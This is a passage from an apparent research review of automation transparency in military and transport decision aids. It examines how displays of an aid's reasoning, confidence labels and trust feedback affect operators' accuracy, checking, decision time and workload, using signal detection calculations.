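Participants with the more transparent display verified the advice less often. Their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was no lower, but they did not take the extra time that high-risk decisions otherwise required. Loft and colleagues see the drop in verification as a benefit, and it may well have been one if people could read from the display what they would otherwise have had to calculate. Reading scores from the aid's graph instead of calculating them from the map would be riskier if the aid's figures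 were often wrong, because the operator would have no independent answer to compare with the aid's.

The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* manipulated risk in the same way but got very different results. Each mission had a blue "Low" or red "High" label, and choosing the wrong vehicle reduced the participant's bonus more on high-risk missions. Risk had no significant effect on hits, correct rejections, sensitivity, bias or decision time. When participants could choose the level of transparency, they chose the high level on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, also not a significant difference.

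The researchers acknowledge that participants may not have felt much risk, but think this unlikely because the same method had worked in the 2021 study. The lack of a calculator in the later study is a more promising explanation. In the earlier study, participants worried about a mission could pay to check further with the calculator. In the later one, they could only examine the figures on the screen more closely, for at most 24 seconds. If they were already doing all they could on low-risk missions, higher stakes could not have made them check much more. This would be easy to test by running the later experiment with and without a calculator.

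The later experiment could also have missed a modest effect on correct rejections, because each participant saw only ten wrong recommendations with each display, split between the two levels of risk. But that would not explain why decision times stayed the same.

The stakes were small. The maximum bonus was 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, an average of 20 cents per mission. The researchers point out that a wrong decision in a military operation can damage equipment or kill people. Operators facing such consequences might check much more, but they would also have other duties to attend to.

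### Giving the operator something to check against

The Army convoy experiment described earlier, in which a note about the time of a report removed the benefit of giving a reason, was the first of two reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Each had 60 participants, split equally among the same three versions of the agent's messages.

The agent, RoboLeader, gave each participant 18 suggestions, six of which were wrong. Participants needed messages from command to recognise the wrong ones. For example, a message might report that a hazard on the original route had cleared. Meanwhile, participants had to look for threats on several camera feeds and answer questions about the situation.

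In the first experiment, the map showed events only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed events on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's explanations covered both routes and how it had weighed each event. The table shows how many of the six wrong suggestions the average participant accepted:

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
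| Both routes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

The most informative comparison is between the groups that saw no reason, because RoboLeader gave them no explanation in either experiment. Information about the second route was associated with a drop from 3.25 to 1.00, slightly more than the drop from adding a reason in the first experiment. When people had this information, adding a reason made no significant difference. In the formula, a fuller map raises s, the chance that a check will expose an error, even without an explanation from the aid.

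The extra information had drawbacks. In the groups without reasons, correct rejections took an average of 7.5 seconds in the first experiment and 10.8 in the second. Participants in the second experiment also rejected between a quarter and a third of RoboLeader's good suggestions. The two experiments used different participants, so comparing them is less reliable than randomly assigning participants to the two kinds of map in a single experiment.

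Participants in the first experiment also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The paper gives decision times for correct rejections for only 14 of the 20 participants who saw no reasons, which implies that the other six never rejected a wrong suggestion. By the same logic, all 20 participants who saw only the reason rejected at least one, as did 18 of the 20 who also saw the time of the report. Part of the benefit of giving reasons may therefore have come from stopping a few people from following the agent every time. Designers would want to distinguish this effect from making everyone slightly more careful.

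Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour, and use decision times to help distinguish complacency from honest mistakes. These times are hard to interpret. In the first experiment, participants who saw only the reason accepted wrong suggestions faster than the other groups, which could suggest carelessness, but they also accepted the fewest. In the second, people who saw the reason took an average of 14.4 seconds to accept a wrong suggestion and 11.3 to reject one. The difference was not significant, but Wright and colleagues think these people probably considered the situation and misjudged it. People with lower working memory capacity also accepted more wrong suggestions in the second experiment. Someone who reads every message but forgets one is not being complacent, and a warning to check more carefully would do little to help them.

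### Which way the aid errs

Two aids can be equally reliable and still need very different kinds of checking. An aid that warns of collisions between drones can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. (This is the aid's false alarm, unlike the false alarms in the earlier scoring of advice, which are the operator's mistakes.) Suppose that 20 of 100 encounters are dangerous and that each of two aids makes eight errors:

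| | Warnings | Share of warnings that are false | Silences | Share of silences that hide a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid that tends to miss threats | 12 | 0 per cent | 88 | 9 per cent |
| Aid that tends to raise false alarms | 28 | 29 per cent | 72 | 0 per cent |

Both aids are 92 per cent reliable. With the first, an operator should obey every warning but keep watching when there is none. With the second, the operator can relax when there is no warning but should check the warnings that do appear.

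Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an aid's warning and "reliance" to mean not acting when the aid is silent. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) examined the idea that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. In its two experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems.

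This pattern could have arisen because one kind of error is more noticeable or because the two affect trust differently. To separate these explanations, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the errors equally noticeable in a simulated drone collision task with 68 participants. Questionnaire ratings of trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds of aid, but participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss threats and relied more on the one that tended to raise false alarms.

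Designers sometimes choose which kind of error an aid makes more often. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, explain that systems for finding underwater mines in sonar images are biased towards false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a mine. An operator who knows this can concentrate on checking the system's detections.

Mission assignment is different because the aid always recommends a vehicle, but the distinction still applies to the hazards behind the recommendation. Operators have reason to search the map for symbols missing from the graph if the planner tends to overlook storms, and to check the symbols on the graph if it tends to count storms that have already passed. In the Western Australian task, the aid omits or miscalculates hazards but never invents them, so participants have no reason to develop the second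 habit.

### Observing how people use advice

People can use advice in at least two ways. They can weigh it along with the other evidence, or they can let it trigger a response more or less by itself. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) had participants detect conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task. They used a computational model to estimate how much participants used the advice in each way with aids of different reliability.

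Suppose an operator accepts Plan A once the evidence for it reaches 10 points. If the aid acts as an adviser, its recommendation might make the operator read ambiguous figures more favourably, but the points still have to come from the figures. If it acts as a trigger, the recommendation might supply 7 points before the operator has looked at anything, so a glance at one favourable bar is enough. The operator would then accept bad advice quickly as well as often. A model that accounts for both choices and response times might use this difference in speed to tell an adviser from a trigger. Hit rates and correct rejection rates don't include response times.

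The distinction matters for transparency displays because better graphs can help an operator who uses the aid as an adviser, but may do little for one who has almost decided before looking at them. Researchers use models to infer these processes from behaviour, though, and can't tell from the models whether an operator looked at a particular storm symbol. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether participants failed to check the transparency information or checked it without understanding it. They suggest tracking participants' eye movements, or masking the information so that participants have to uncover it.

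In the storm mission, the aid omits a storm on Vehicle 1's path and wrongly recommends that vehicle. An eye tracker could show whether a participant who accepted the advice had looked at the storm on the map and at Vehicle 1's time on the graph. Someone who looked at neither did not check. Someone who looked back and forth between them probably tried to check and either missed the discrepancy or decided that it didn't matter. The researchers could find out which by asking, right after the decision, whether the aid had counted the storm. A participant who looked at neither might need a reason to look, while one who tried to check might need a display that makes the discrepancy easier to see.

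In the RoboLeader experiments, Wright and colleagues measured workload with an eye tracker that recorded 120 samples a second. They averaged pupil size and the number and length of fixations over entire missions. These averages can't show whether a participant read the message from command that contradicted a particular suggestion. Counting looks at that message between its arrival and the decision would be more useful.

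Masking could hide the map's hazards and the aid's bars until the participant clicked on them. The computer would then record exactly what each person uncovered, in what order and for how long. But every click adds effort, and the expected-value account implies that people will check less as effort increases. A masked display could therefore make operators look less careful than they would be with everything in view. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing the correct rejection rates of participants given a masked display with those of participants given an ordinary one.

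## Time pressure, other duties and workload

A display that shows more of the aid's reasoning gives the operator more to read, which should slow decisions and add to the workload. It can also do some of the operator's work, such as adding a storm's delay to a vehicle's travel time, which should speed decisions and reduce the workload. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the operator uses the display.

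Suppose an operator needs 16 seconds to solve a mission from the map and 5 seconds to read the aid's graph. Comparing the symbols and amounts on the two, without redoing the arithmetic, takes 11 seconds:

| Strategy | Time | Can it expose an error in the aid's figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the mission from the map | 16 seconds | Yes |
| Solve it from the map, then read the graph | 21 seconds | Yes |
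| Compare the graph with the map | 11 seconds | Yes |
| Read only the graph | 5 seconds | No |

A short decision time doesn't show that a display is working as intended. Designers hope that operators will compare the graph with the map, but operators who read only the graph decide even faster.

If this operator had only 12 seconds, they would not have time to solve the mission from the map. A transparent display should then be especially valuable, because it would let them check the advice in that time.

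### Twelve seconds instead of 25

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) used the Western Australian vehicle task and gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy and raised trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

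According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, high transparency improved accuracy more by helping participants accept good advice than by helping them reject bad advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid and did not change their workload.

A display can help operators who are short of time without making up for all the accuracy they lose by hurrying. Suppose a fuller display raises accuracy from 0.82 to 0.87 when operators have 25 seconds, and from 0.74 to 0.79 when they have 12. Operators with the fuller display and 12 seconds would still be less accurate than operators with the basic display and 25 seconds, so a commander who introduced the fuller display and halved the time for each decision would end up with more mistakes.

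Twelve seconds is very little time for this task. When Gegoff and colleagues (2023) allowed 60 seconds, the average correct decision took 13.5 seconds even with high transparency, although that time included judging the accuracy of the aid's information. A 12-second limit would probably interrupt many people's usual checks with either display. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process transparency information. If hurried operators keep reading the graph but stop looking at the map, they skip the part of the check that exposes errors.

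Hurried operators also have a good reason to agree with the aid more often. The operator in the earlier signal detection example, whose d-prime was 1.81, would make the most correct choices with a correct rejection rate of 0.55. If time pressure lowered d-prime to 1.20, the best c would be about -1.16 and the correct rejection rate would fall to 0.29, so the operator would accept about 70 per cent of the bad advice. If bad advice could get people killed, the commander would need to allow more time or tell operators to reject doubtful plans.

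### Adding a second task

In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (2023), Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft examined what happens when people doing the vehicle task also have another task to do without automated help. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites this experiment as evidence that transparency does not offset the loss of accuracy caused by other duties.

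*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that high transparency helped participants tell good advice from bad, again mainly by raising the hit rate, and made them more inclined to agree with the aid. Overall, high transparency did not change decision time or workload.

Unlike a short time limit, a second task makes the operator leave the mission and come back to it. An operator might have checked the ground vehicle's travel time against the map and be about to check its discoverability when a radio message needs a reply. When the operator returns, the graph still shows the aid's scores, but not which of them the operator has already checked. The operator has to remember, start again or accept the remaining scores without checking them. A more detailed graph makes each comparison easier but adds more comparisons to keep track of. This may be one reason transparency didn't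 offset the negative effect of the second task, although the results do not establish it.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that high transparency could be particularly useful to people with other duties, because it lets them verify advice efficiently. The two experiments, whose participants were students with a couple of hours' practice, give little support for this. It might still be true of operators who have used the same display for months and can compare the graph with the map almost at a glance.

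### Context for a surveillance planner

*Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* describes an experiment on a different kind of assignment, in which 17 participants reassigned surveillance and reconnaissance assets at short notice and replanned their routes. They worked under low or high task demand, either manually, with an aid that recommended a decision, or with an aid that also displayed contextual information. The aid was 80 per cent reliable. The researchers measured how much surveillance coverage participants achieved and how quickly they replanned.

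When the aid was right, participants achieved significantly better coverage than they did manually. Their performance suffered when the aid was wrong, but contextual information reduced the loss.

Here, context means the current state of the factors that affect the recommendation's reliability. For example, a planner might send a drone with an ordinary camera to a site because its weather data show a clear sky. A display of the planner's reasoning would show that it had assumed good visibility, while a display of context could show that cloud now covers the site, giving the operator a reason to doubt the plan. The fuller map in the second RoboLeader experiment may also have helped people by giving them something to check the advice against.

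The experiment was small, and the aid failed on only one trial in five. The paper concludes that context "helps overcome" the harmful effects of imperfect automation, but the experiment showed only that context reduced some of them. The reported benefit was on trials where the aid failed, which doesn't show that context especially helps busy operators.

Coverage also differs from a correct rejection rate because a poor route may still cover half of the area, and an operator who can't find the best route may be able to improve a bad one. Context could therefore have helped participants limit the damage from bad advice without helping them reject more of it. Participants in the Western Australian task can't partly correct bad advice, because they can only choose one vehicle or the other.

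### Why the results for speed and workload differ

In 2025, as in 2023, Gegoff and colleagues found that decisions were faster and workload was lower with high than with medium levels of information. They credit the graphics for the 2023 results, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments on time pressure and a second task used much the same vehicle task and found no reduction in workload.

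Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the effect on workload is small. Among participants in the 2024 experiment who saw the advice without any statement of the aid's confidence, high transparency raised the hit rate by 0.70 standard deviations and shortened correct decisions by 0.42, but lowered workload by only 0.16. Judging from the test results, a similar experiment would need about 110 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a workload difference that small.

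The time a display saves probably also depends on the work it replaces. The graph in the vehicle task saves operators arithmetic, but a display saves less time when the operator's job is to understand what the automation is doing. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency and two of complexity.

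More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic slowed them down and raised their workload at every level of transparency, though transparency removed the effect of complexity on how well they understood the system's reasoning. The extra information was therefore useful, but a navigator close to a collision might not have time to read it. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in using transparency for time-critical tasks.

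Average decision times can also hide how long people take to find errors. The Western Australian averages cover only correct decisions, most of which are acceptances of good advice. With an 80 per cent reliable aid, a hit rate of 0.92 and a correct rejection rate of 0.67, acceptances make up about 85 per cent of correct decisions. The average could therefore fall because people accept good advice faster, even if they take just as long to find an error.

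Decision time could also fall because people check less, as they did with the more transparent display in the experiment by Loft and colleagues. Researchers could learn more by reporting separate times for each combination of good or bad advice and acceptance or rejection. People should reject bad advice more often and more quickly if a display makes errors easier to find, but accept it more often and more quickly if the display makes them careless.

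### A display that increased workload

Bond, Glenister and colleagues found in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (2021) that workload rose with transparency. They studied automated crew members for training on the P-8A, a US Navy patrol aircraft whose tactical coordinator handles many spoken reports. To test this with the general public, they built a game in which 45 participants used five drones to catch particular fish. Two drones took spoken commands, and the other three reported the size, pattern and movement of the fish.

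Each participant was in one of three transparency groups. If a drone couldn't drop its fishing line, the low-transparency version showed only "Error". The medium version added that the problem was with deployment, and the high version also gave the cause, such as running out of a certain bait.

Workload was significantly higher with high transparency than with low, particularly for mental demand and time pressure. Neither fishing performance nor situation awareness improved. Bond and colleagues think this was probably because participants had to monitor a constant stream of long spoken reports while waiting for a chance to give a command.

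An operator can glance at the part of a graph that matters, but has to wait for the relevant words in a spoken report. Spoken reports also reduce the time the operator has to speak. If three drones each report once every 30 seconds, 3-second reports leave the operator 21 seconds free to speak, and 8-second reports leave only 6.

The experiment is weak evidence against transparency in general. Each group had only 14 to 16 people, and Bond and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have been too hard. The high-transparency group also caught no wrong fish, which suggests the extra information was of some use. The drones didn't recommend decisions for participants to accept or reject, so the experiment couldn't test for misuse.

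Making the drones easier to command seems to have helped more than providing more explanations. Participants who could write their own commands had an average fishing accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.39 for those who had to learn a fixed set. They also rated their frustration much lower, at 45 out of 100 rather than 68.

### What these tasks leave out

In most of the Western Australian experiments, participants make one choice at a time, on one screen, and the next mission doesn't begin until they have finished. Operators in the field have to assign vehicles while carrying out their other supervisory duties. Kilgore and Voshell point out that automation shifts operators' work from steering vehicles to monitoring, coordination and troubleshooting, with frequent replanning as the mission changes.

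The number of vehicles also affects workload. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators monitored the health of their drones, analysed sensor data and reassigned drones where necessary. They found three drones relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six, mainly because the number of interactions between drones grew. Three drones form three pairs that could conflict, while seven form 21. A graph that compares two vehicles on three capabilities would not show how sending one of them affects the rest of the fleet.

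Studies of transparency displays have also left out interruptions. *The effects of cues on task interruption recovery* describes two experiments in which cues pointing to the next action helped people resume their work after an interruption, especially when they were tired. The transparency displays tested so far show the aid's progress through the problem but not the operator's. A vehicle display could provide a similar cue by marking the next score to check.

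Operators also hand vehicles over to one another, for example at the end of a shift. The new operator may see that a colleague approved Plan A without knowing whether the colleague checked it. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines how coordinating several aircraft between operators makes their work more complex. Control can also pass between a person and the automation. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of both these handoffs and transparency.

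Finally, a plan can change while the operator is checking it. Suppose the operator has confirmed that the ground vehicle is faster when a new storm report arrives and the planner recalculates its scores. The operator may not notice the change and may approve the new plan because the old one was sound. If updates arrive at random and average one a minute, the chance of at least one during a check lasting t seconds is:

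1 - e^(-t/60)

In 2023, an average correct decision took 18.0 seconds with medium transparency and 13.5 seconds with high transparency. The chance that the figures change in that time is about 26 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. Faster checks would therefore leave fewer decisions based on outdated figures, a benefit that experiments with fixed missions cannot measure. But a more detailed graph also has more figures that could change without the operator noticing.

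## Confidence statements and trust feedback

An operator who can't check every recommendation needs some way to pick the ones worth checking. Designers have tried to help by adding short statements about uncertainty or trust to the display. In the storm mission, such statements might read:

- "The storm report is two hours old." This is environmental uncertainty, a doubt about something the aid used as an input.
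- "Somewhat confident in Plan A." This is confidence information, the aid's own estimate of how likely its advice is to be correct.
- "Take your time and check the display." This is trust feedback, which the software gives when the operator seems to trust the aid too much or too little.

The age of the storm report gives the operator something specific to check. The confidence statement is a reason for suspicion, but it applies to the whole recommendation and doesn't identify any particular figure as doubtful. Trust feedback contains no information about the current mission. The Army displays that improved the use of advice, including the fullest one tested by Stowers and colleagues, described environmental uncertainty, so their success is not evidence that confidence statements or trust feedback work.

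### Highly confident or somewhat confident

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the 2024 experiment that compared low with high transparency over 200 missions, also tested confidence labels. For 67 of its 131 participants, a label with each recommendation described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The other 64 saw no labels. Participants learned in training that "highly" meant 90 per cent confident and "somewhat" meant 60 per cent.

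Both figures were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 50 were labelled highly confident and 50 somewhat confident. The advice was correct on 45 of the highly confident missions and 30 of the somewhat confident ones, or 75 per cent overall.

The researchers hoped the labels and the transparency display would reinforce each other. According to the expected-value account, a "somewhat confident" label makes a check more worthwhile, and a fuller display should make that check more productive.

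Overall, the labels made no significant difference to any measure. The hit rate was 0.89 with labels and 0.88 without, and the correct rejection rate was 0.72 with labels and 0.73 without. The labels didn't increase the benefit of transparency either. The closest result to an interaction was in the hit rate (p = 0.05), which high transparency raised by six points without labels but only four points with them.

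Participants did use the labels, however. The table shows the results for those who saw them:

| Measure | Display | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Low transparency | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Hit rate | High transparency | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Correct rejection rate | Low transparency | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Correct rejection rate | High transparency | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Seconds per correct decision | Low transparency | 12.2 | 11.8 |
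| Seconds per correct decision | High transparency | 10.8 | 9.8 |

When the aid was only somewhat confident, participants agreed with it less, took longer and reported slightly more workload. Their sensitivity was about the same at either confidence level, so they seem to have become more sceptical without becoming better at finding errors. However, sensitivity when the aid was highly confident is a very rough estimate, with only five wrong recommendations per block. When the aid was somewhat confident, and people had the best reason to study the display, high transparency raised the correct rejection rate by only one point.

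The researchers think the labels had little overall effect because the two were equally common and their effects roughly balanced out. That explains why participants' average bias didn't change, but not why they made no more correct choices, since someone who becomes more suspicious on the right missions should choose correctly more often.

### How much could the labels have helped?

Consider an ideal operator with a d-prime of 1.8, close to the participants' average, who always has the best bias for accuracy. Without labels, the advice is correct on 75 per cent of missions, so the formula for the best bias gives:

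c = ln(0.25/0.75) / 1.8 = -0.61

Two more formulas turn this into rates. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion:

hit rate = Φ(d-prime/2 - c) = Φ(1.51) = 0.93

correct rejection rate = Φ(d-prime/2 + c) = Φ(0.29) = 0.61

Accuracy is then 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.61, or 0.85. An operator who can see the labels can do the same calculation for each one:

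| Label | Advice correct | Best c | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 per cent | -0.61 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Somewhat confident | 60 per cent | -0.23 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Highly confident | 90 per cent | -1.22 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.92 |

Since the labels are equally common, overall accuracy with them is the average of 0.82 and 0.92, or 0.87. Perfect use of the labels would produce only about two more correct choices per 100 missions. The gain is small because even advice with the lower confidence label is more likely to be right than wrong, and operators with good evidence of their own change their minds only in close cases.

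Almost all of this gain comes from rejecting more bad advice. Across both labels, the ideal operator's correct rejection rate rises from 0.61 to about 0.67, while the hit rate hardly changes. By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size would detect a six-point gain less than half the time, because participants varied so much in their correct rejection rates. The null result was therefore likely even if participants had used the labels well.

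Participants used the "somewhat confident" label much better than the "highly confident" one. On somewhat confident missions, the average rates at which they accepted good advice and rejected bad advice were almost identical to the ideal operator's. On highly confident missions, they accepted 91 per cent of the good advice, compared with the ideal operator's 98 per cent, and rejected 64 per cent of the bad advice, compared with 37 per cent. They made the right choice on about 88 per cent of these missions, and would have been right on 90 per cent if they had accepted all the advice.

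The calculation probably overstates how much such labels could reduce bias in the field, because it assumes that the label adds information the operator doesn't already have. The labels did so in the experiment because the researchers assigned them at random within the sets of correct and incorrect recommendations. A real aid would probably report lower confidence when two vehicles had similar scores, which an operator can often see without a label.

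However, labels could also help an operator decide how to use limited time, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose an operator can check only half of 100 missions, and a check exposes 80 per cent of wrong advice. Checking 50 missions at random would catch about 10 of the 25 wrong recommendations, for an accuracy of 85 per cent. Checking the 50 missions labelled "somewhat confident" would catch 16, for an accuracy of 91 per cent.

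The researchers make a similar suggestion, noting that graded alarms, which might distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", improved performance in studies where participants also had a second task. Participants in the confidence experiment had no second task, and their correct decisions took, on average, less than half of the 25 seconds available.

### When low confidence means the advice is probably wrong

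McGuirl and Sarter (2006) reported better results with pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

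One important difference is what low confidence meant. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the icing aid was correct on 89 per cent of trials when its confidence was high and on only 25 per cent when it was low. The next table repeats the ideal-operator calculation for both pairs of labels, again assuming that the two labels are equally common and that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. It also includes an operator who has no evidence apart from the label, for example because there is no time to check:

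| Accuracy of advice by label | No other evidence: without labels | No other evidence: with labels | d-prime of 1.8: without labels | d-prime of 1.8: with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 60 per cent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 89 and 25 per cent | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Learning that the advice is 60 per cent likely to be right does not help an operator who has no other evidence, because accepting it is still the best choice. If the operator learns that it is only 25 per cent likely to be right, the best choice is to reject it.

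Some of the pilots reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. That strategy would be right on 75 per cent of low-confidence trials, but it would reject all the correct advice on those trials. The ideal operator with a d-prime of 1.8 would accept about 61 per cent of that correct advice and would be right on 85 per cent of these trials.

Mission assignment rarely offers gains this large. If an aid choosing between two vehicles were right only 25 per cent of the time when its confidence was low, its designers could make it recommend the other vehicle in those cases, and it would be right 75 per cent of the time. In a larger fleet, the designers couldn't simply switch the recommendation, but an operator who rejected it would still have to find the right vehicle.

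The pilots who saw updated confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. An operator who has sent the wrong vehicle can sometimes recall it, but a mission in the Western Australian task ends as soon as the participant chooses.

### Explanations and percentages for avoiding collisions

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested confidence percentages in a simulated ship-steering task, after a first experiment on a different kind of statement. Students steered a ship to avoid another vessel while an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. Collision regulations favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes safer or more efficient.

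In the first experiment, the researchers told all 72 participants beforehand that Caskade took the regulations into account. When its advice was correct, participants followed 82 per cent of its right-turn recommendations and 61 per cent of its left-turn recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues compare the left-turn figure with 48 per cent in an earlier study, where the aid ignored the regulations, and conclude that the explanation made people more willing to break the rule on Caskade's advice.

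This is a reasonable idea, since people may find it easier to accept an exception if they know that the aid takes the rule into account. But the evidence for it is weak. The two studies used different algorithms as well as different instructions, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. Pharmer and colleagues also report 63 per cent compliance with left-turn advice in the earlier study. If that is the right comparison, compliance did not rise.

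The second experiment had 56 participants. Half of them saw a percentage showing Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. Caskade was less confident, and more often wrong, when left and right turns would be almost equally safe. The compliance figures here combine participants who saw the percentages with those who didn't:

| Difficulty | Turn recommendations | Displayed confidence | Advice correct | Participants complied |
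|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 75–80 per cent | 100 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74 per cent | 73 per cent | 73 per cent |
| High | 12 | 65–69 per cent | 59 per cent | 64 per cent |

The percentages had no significant effect on compliance, safety or trust. Participants who saw them followed 61 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51 per cent among those who did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the percentages helped people catch errors. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

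Participants followed the aid less when the problem was hard, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. Perhaps they had learned from feedback that the aid often erred on hard problems. If they could already recognise those problems by looking at the ships, the percentages added little information.

### When the aid is confidently wrong

The percentages in the ship experiment also covered too narrow a range. Caskade's accuracy varied by 41 points between the easiest and hardest problems, but its displayed confidence varied by 15 at most. Advice shown with 78 per cent confidence was always right, but participants had no way of knowing this.

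A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the share of advice that is correct. For example, a calibrated aid is right on 90 per cent of the missions for which it displays 90 per cent. Caskade's average confidence was about 72 per cent and its turn recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time, so it was well calibrated on average, but it was not well calibrated on the easiest or hardest problems. An aid that is right on 75 per cent of missions and displays "75 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use the figure to decide which missions to check.

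Testing calibration takes many missions. If an aid displays 90 per cent confidence on 50 missions and is right on 45 of them, its true accuracy on such missions could plausibly be from 79 to 96 per cent.

An aid can report high confidence because relevant information is missing from its data. In the storm mission, leaving out the storm gives the aid's wrong answer a wider lead than the right answer would have with the storm included. If the designers based confidence on the size of the lead, the aid would report more confidence in the wrong answer than in the right one. It could reasonably report less confidence when a weather report is old or the scores are close, but not because of a storm that is absent from its data.

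In the 2024 experiment, 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block had the "somewhat confident" label. The researchers could arrange this because they knew which recommendations were wrong. A planner that had overlooked the same hazards would have lacked this information, so its labels would probably have been less useful. The researchers warn that labels can mislead operators when the automation has missed information or can't get it.

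Suppose that a fault in the weather feed lowers the accuracy of highly confident advice from 90 to 70 per cent, and nobody notices. Per 100 highly confident missions, two operators with a d-prime of 1.8 would do as follows:

| Operator | Correct choices | Bad recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully to the label (c = -1.22) | 80 | 19 |
| Ignores the label (c = -0.61) | 84 | 12 |

On these missions, relying on the label now loses about four correct choices, twice as many as it gained when the label was accurate. The participants in the 2024 experiment were much less willing than the ideal operator to rely on highly confident advice, so a fault like this would probably have harmed their performance less. High transparency didn't clearly protect them from advice that was confident but wrong. The correct rejection rate on missions with highly confident advice rose from 0.62 to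 0.67 with high transparency, but the effect of transparency on correct rejections was not significant.

### Feedback on the operator's trust

Software that gives feedback on an operator's trust first has to estimate that trust, by asking the operator or by observing how often they accept advice. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of trust. Pharmer and colleagues asked participants at the end of each experiment how much they had trusted Caskade, and compared the answers with how often they had followed its advice. The correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 for people who saw the confidence percentages and 0.67 for those who didn't.

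Judging by the squares of these correlations, trust could account for about 20 per cent of the variation in compliance in the first experiment and 35 to 45 per cent in the second. The real link may be somewhat stronger, since a single question at the end of a session is a crude measure of trust. But Pharmer and colleagues point out that other things also affect compliance. A high workload, for instance, may make people follow an aid more without trusting it more. An operator who accepts every plan because three other vehicles need attention would gain little from a warning about overtrust.

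*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested trust feedback in the Western Australian vehicle task. All participants used both low and high transparency, and some also received feedback. When their trust was inappropriate, the feedback instructed them to take their time and check the display carefully. High transparency improved decision accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy or increase the benefits of transparency.

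One possible reason is that telling people to check carefully doesn't help if they have already looked at the graph and missed the error. The confidence experiment is consistent with this, since participants spent longer on "somewhat confident" missions but didn't get noticeably better at telling good advice from bad.

Identifying which operators to warn is also hard. Suppose the software warns anyone who has accepted at least three of the last five wrong recommendations. At any given time, an operator who normally rejects 70 per cent of bad advice would have about a one in six chance of getting an unnecessary warning. One who normally rejects only 40 per cent would have about a one in three chance of getting no warning. A longer record would reduce both problems but delay the warning. In the field, the software could seldom even determine which recommendations had been wrong.

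Trust feedback has worked elsewhere. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a system that detected overtrust and undertrust and offered cues to correct them, which improved both trust and the joint performance of person and machine. It also describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, a method for deciding when to show confidence information instead of showing it all the time. One reason to be selective is that continually monitoring this information can add to a person's workload.

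Trust feedback may suit a different problem from the one in the vehicle task. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* addresses people who fail to adjust their trust when an agent's reliability changes, and a well-timed cue can alert them to a change they haven't noticed. Participants in the vehicle task have less need of such a cue because they usually learn after every mission whether the aid was right. A more promising test would make the aid less reliable partway through the session, stop telling participants whether its advice was correct, and measure how soon they began to reject more of it with and without trust cues.

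## Operator-selected transparency and displays without a recommendation

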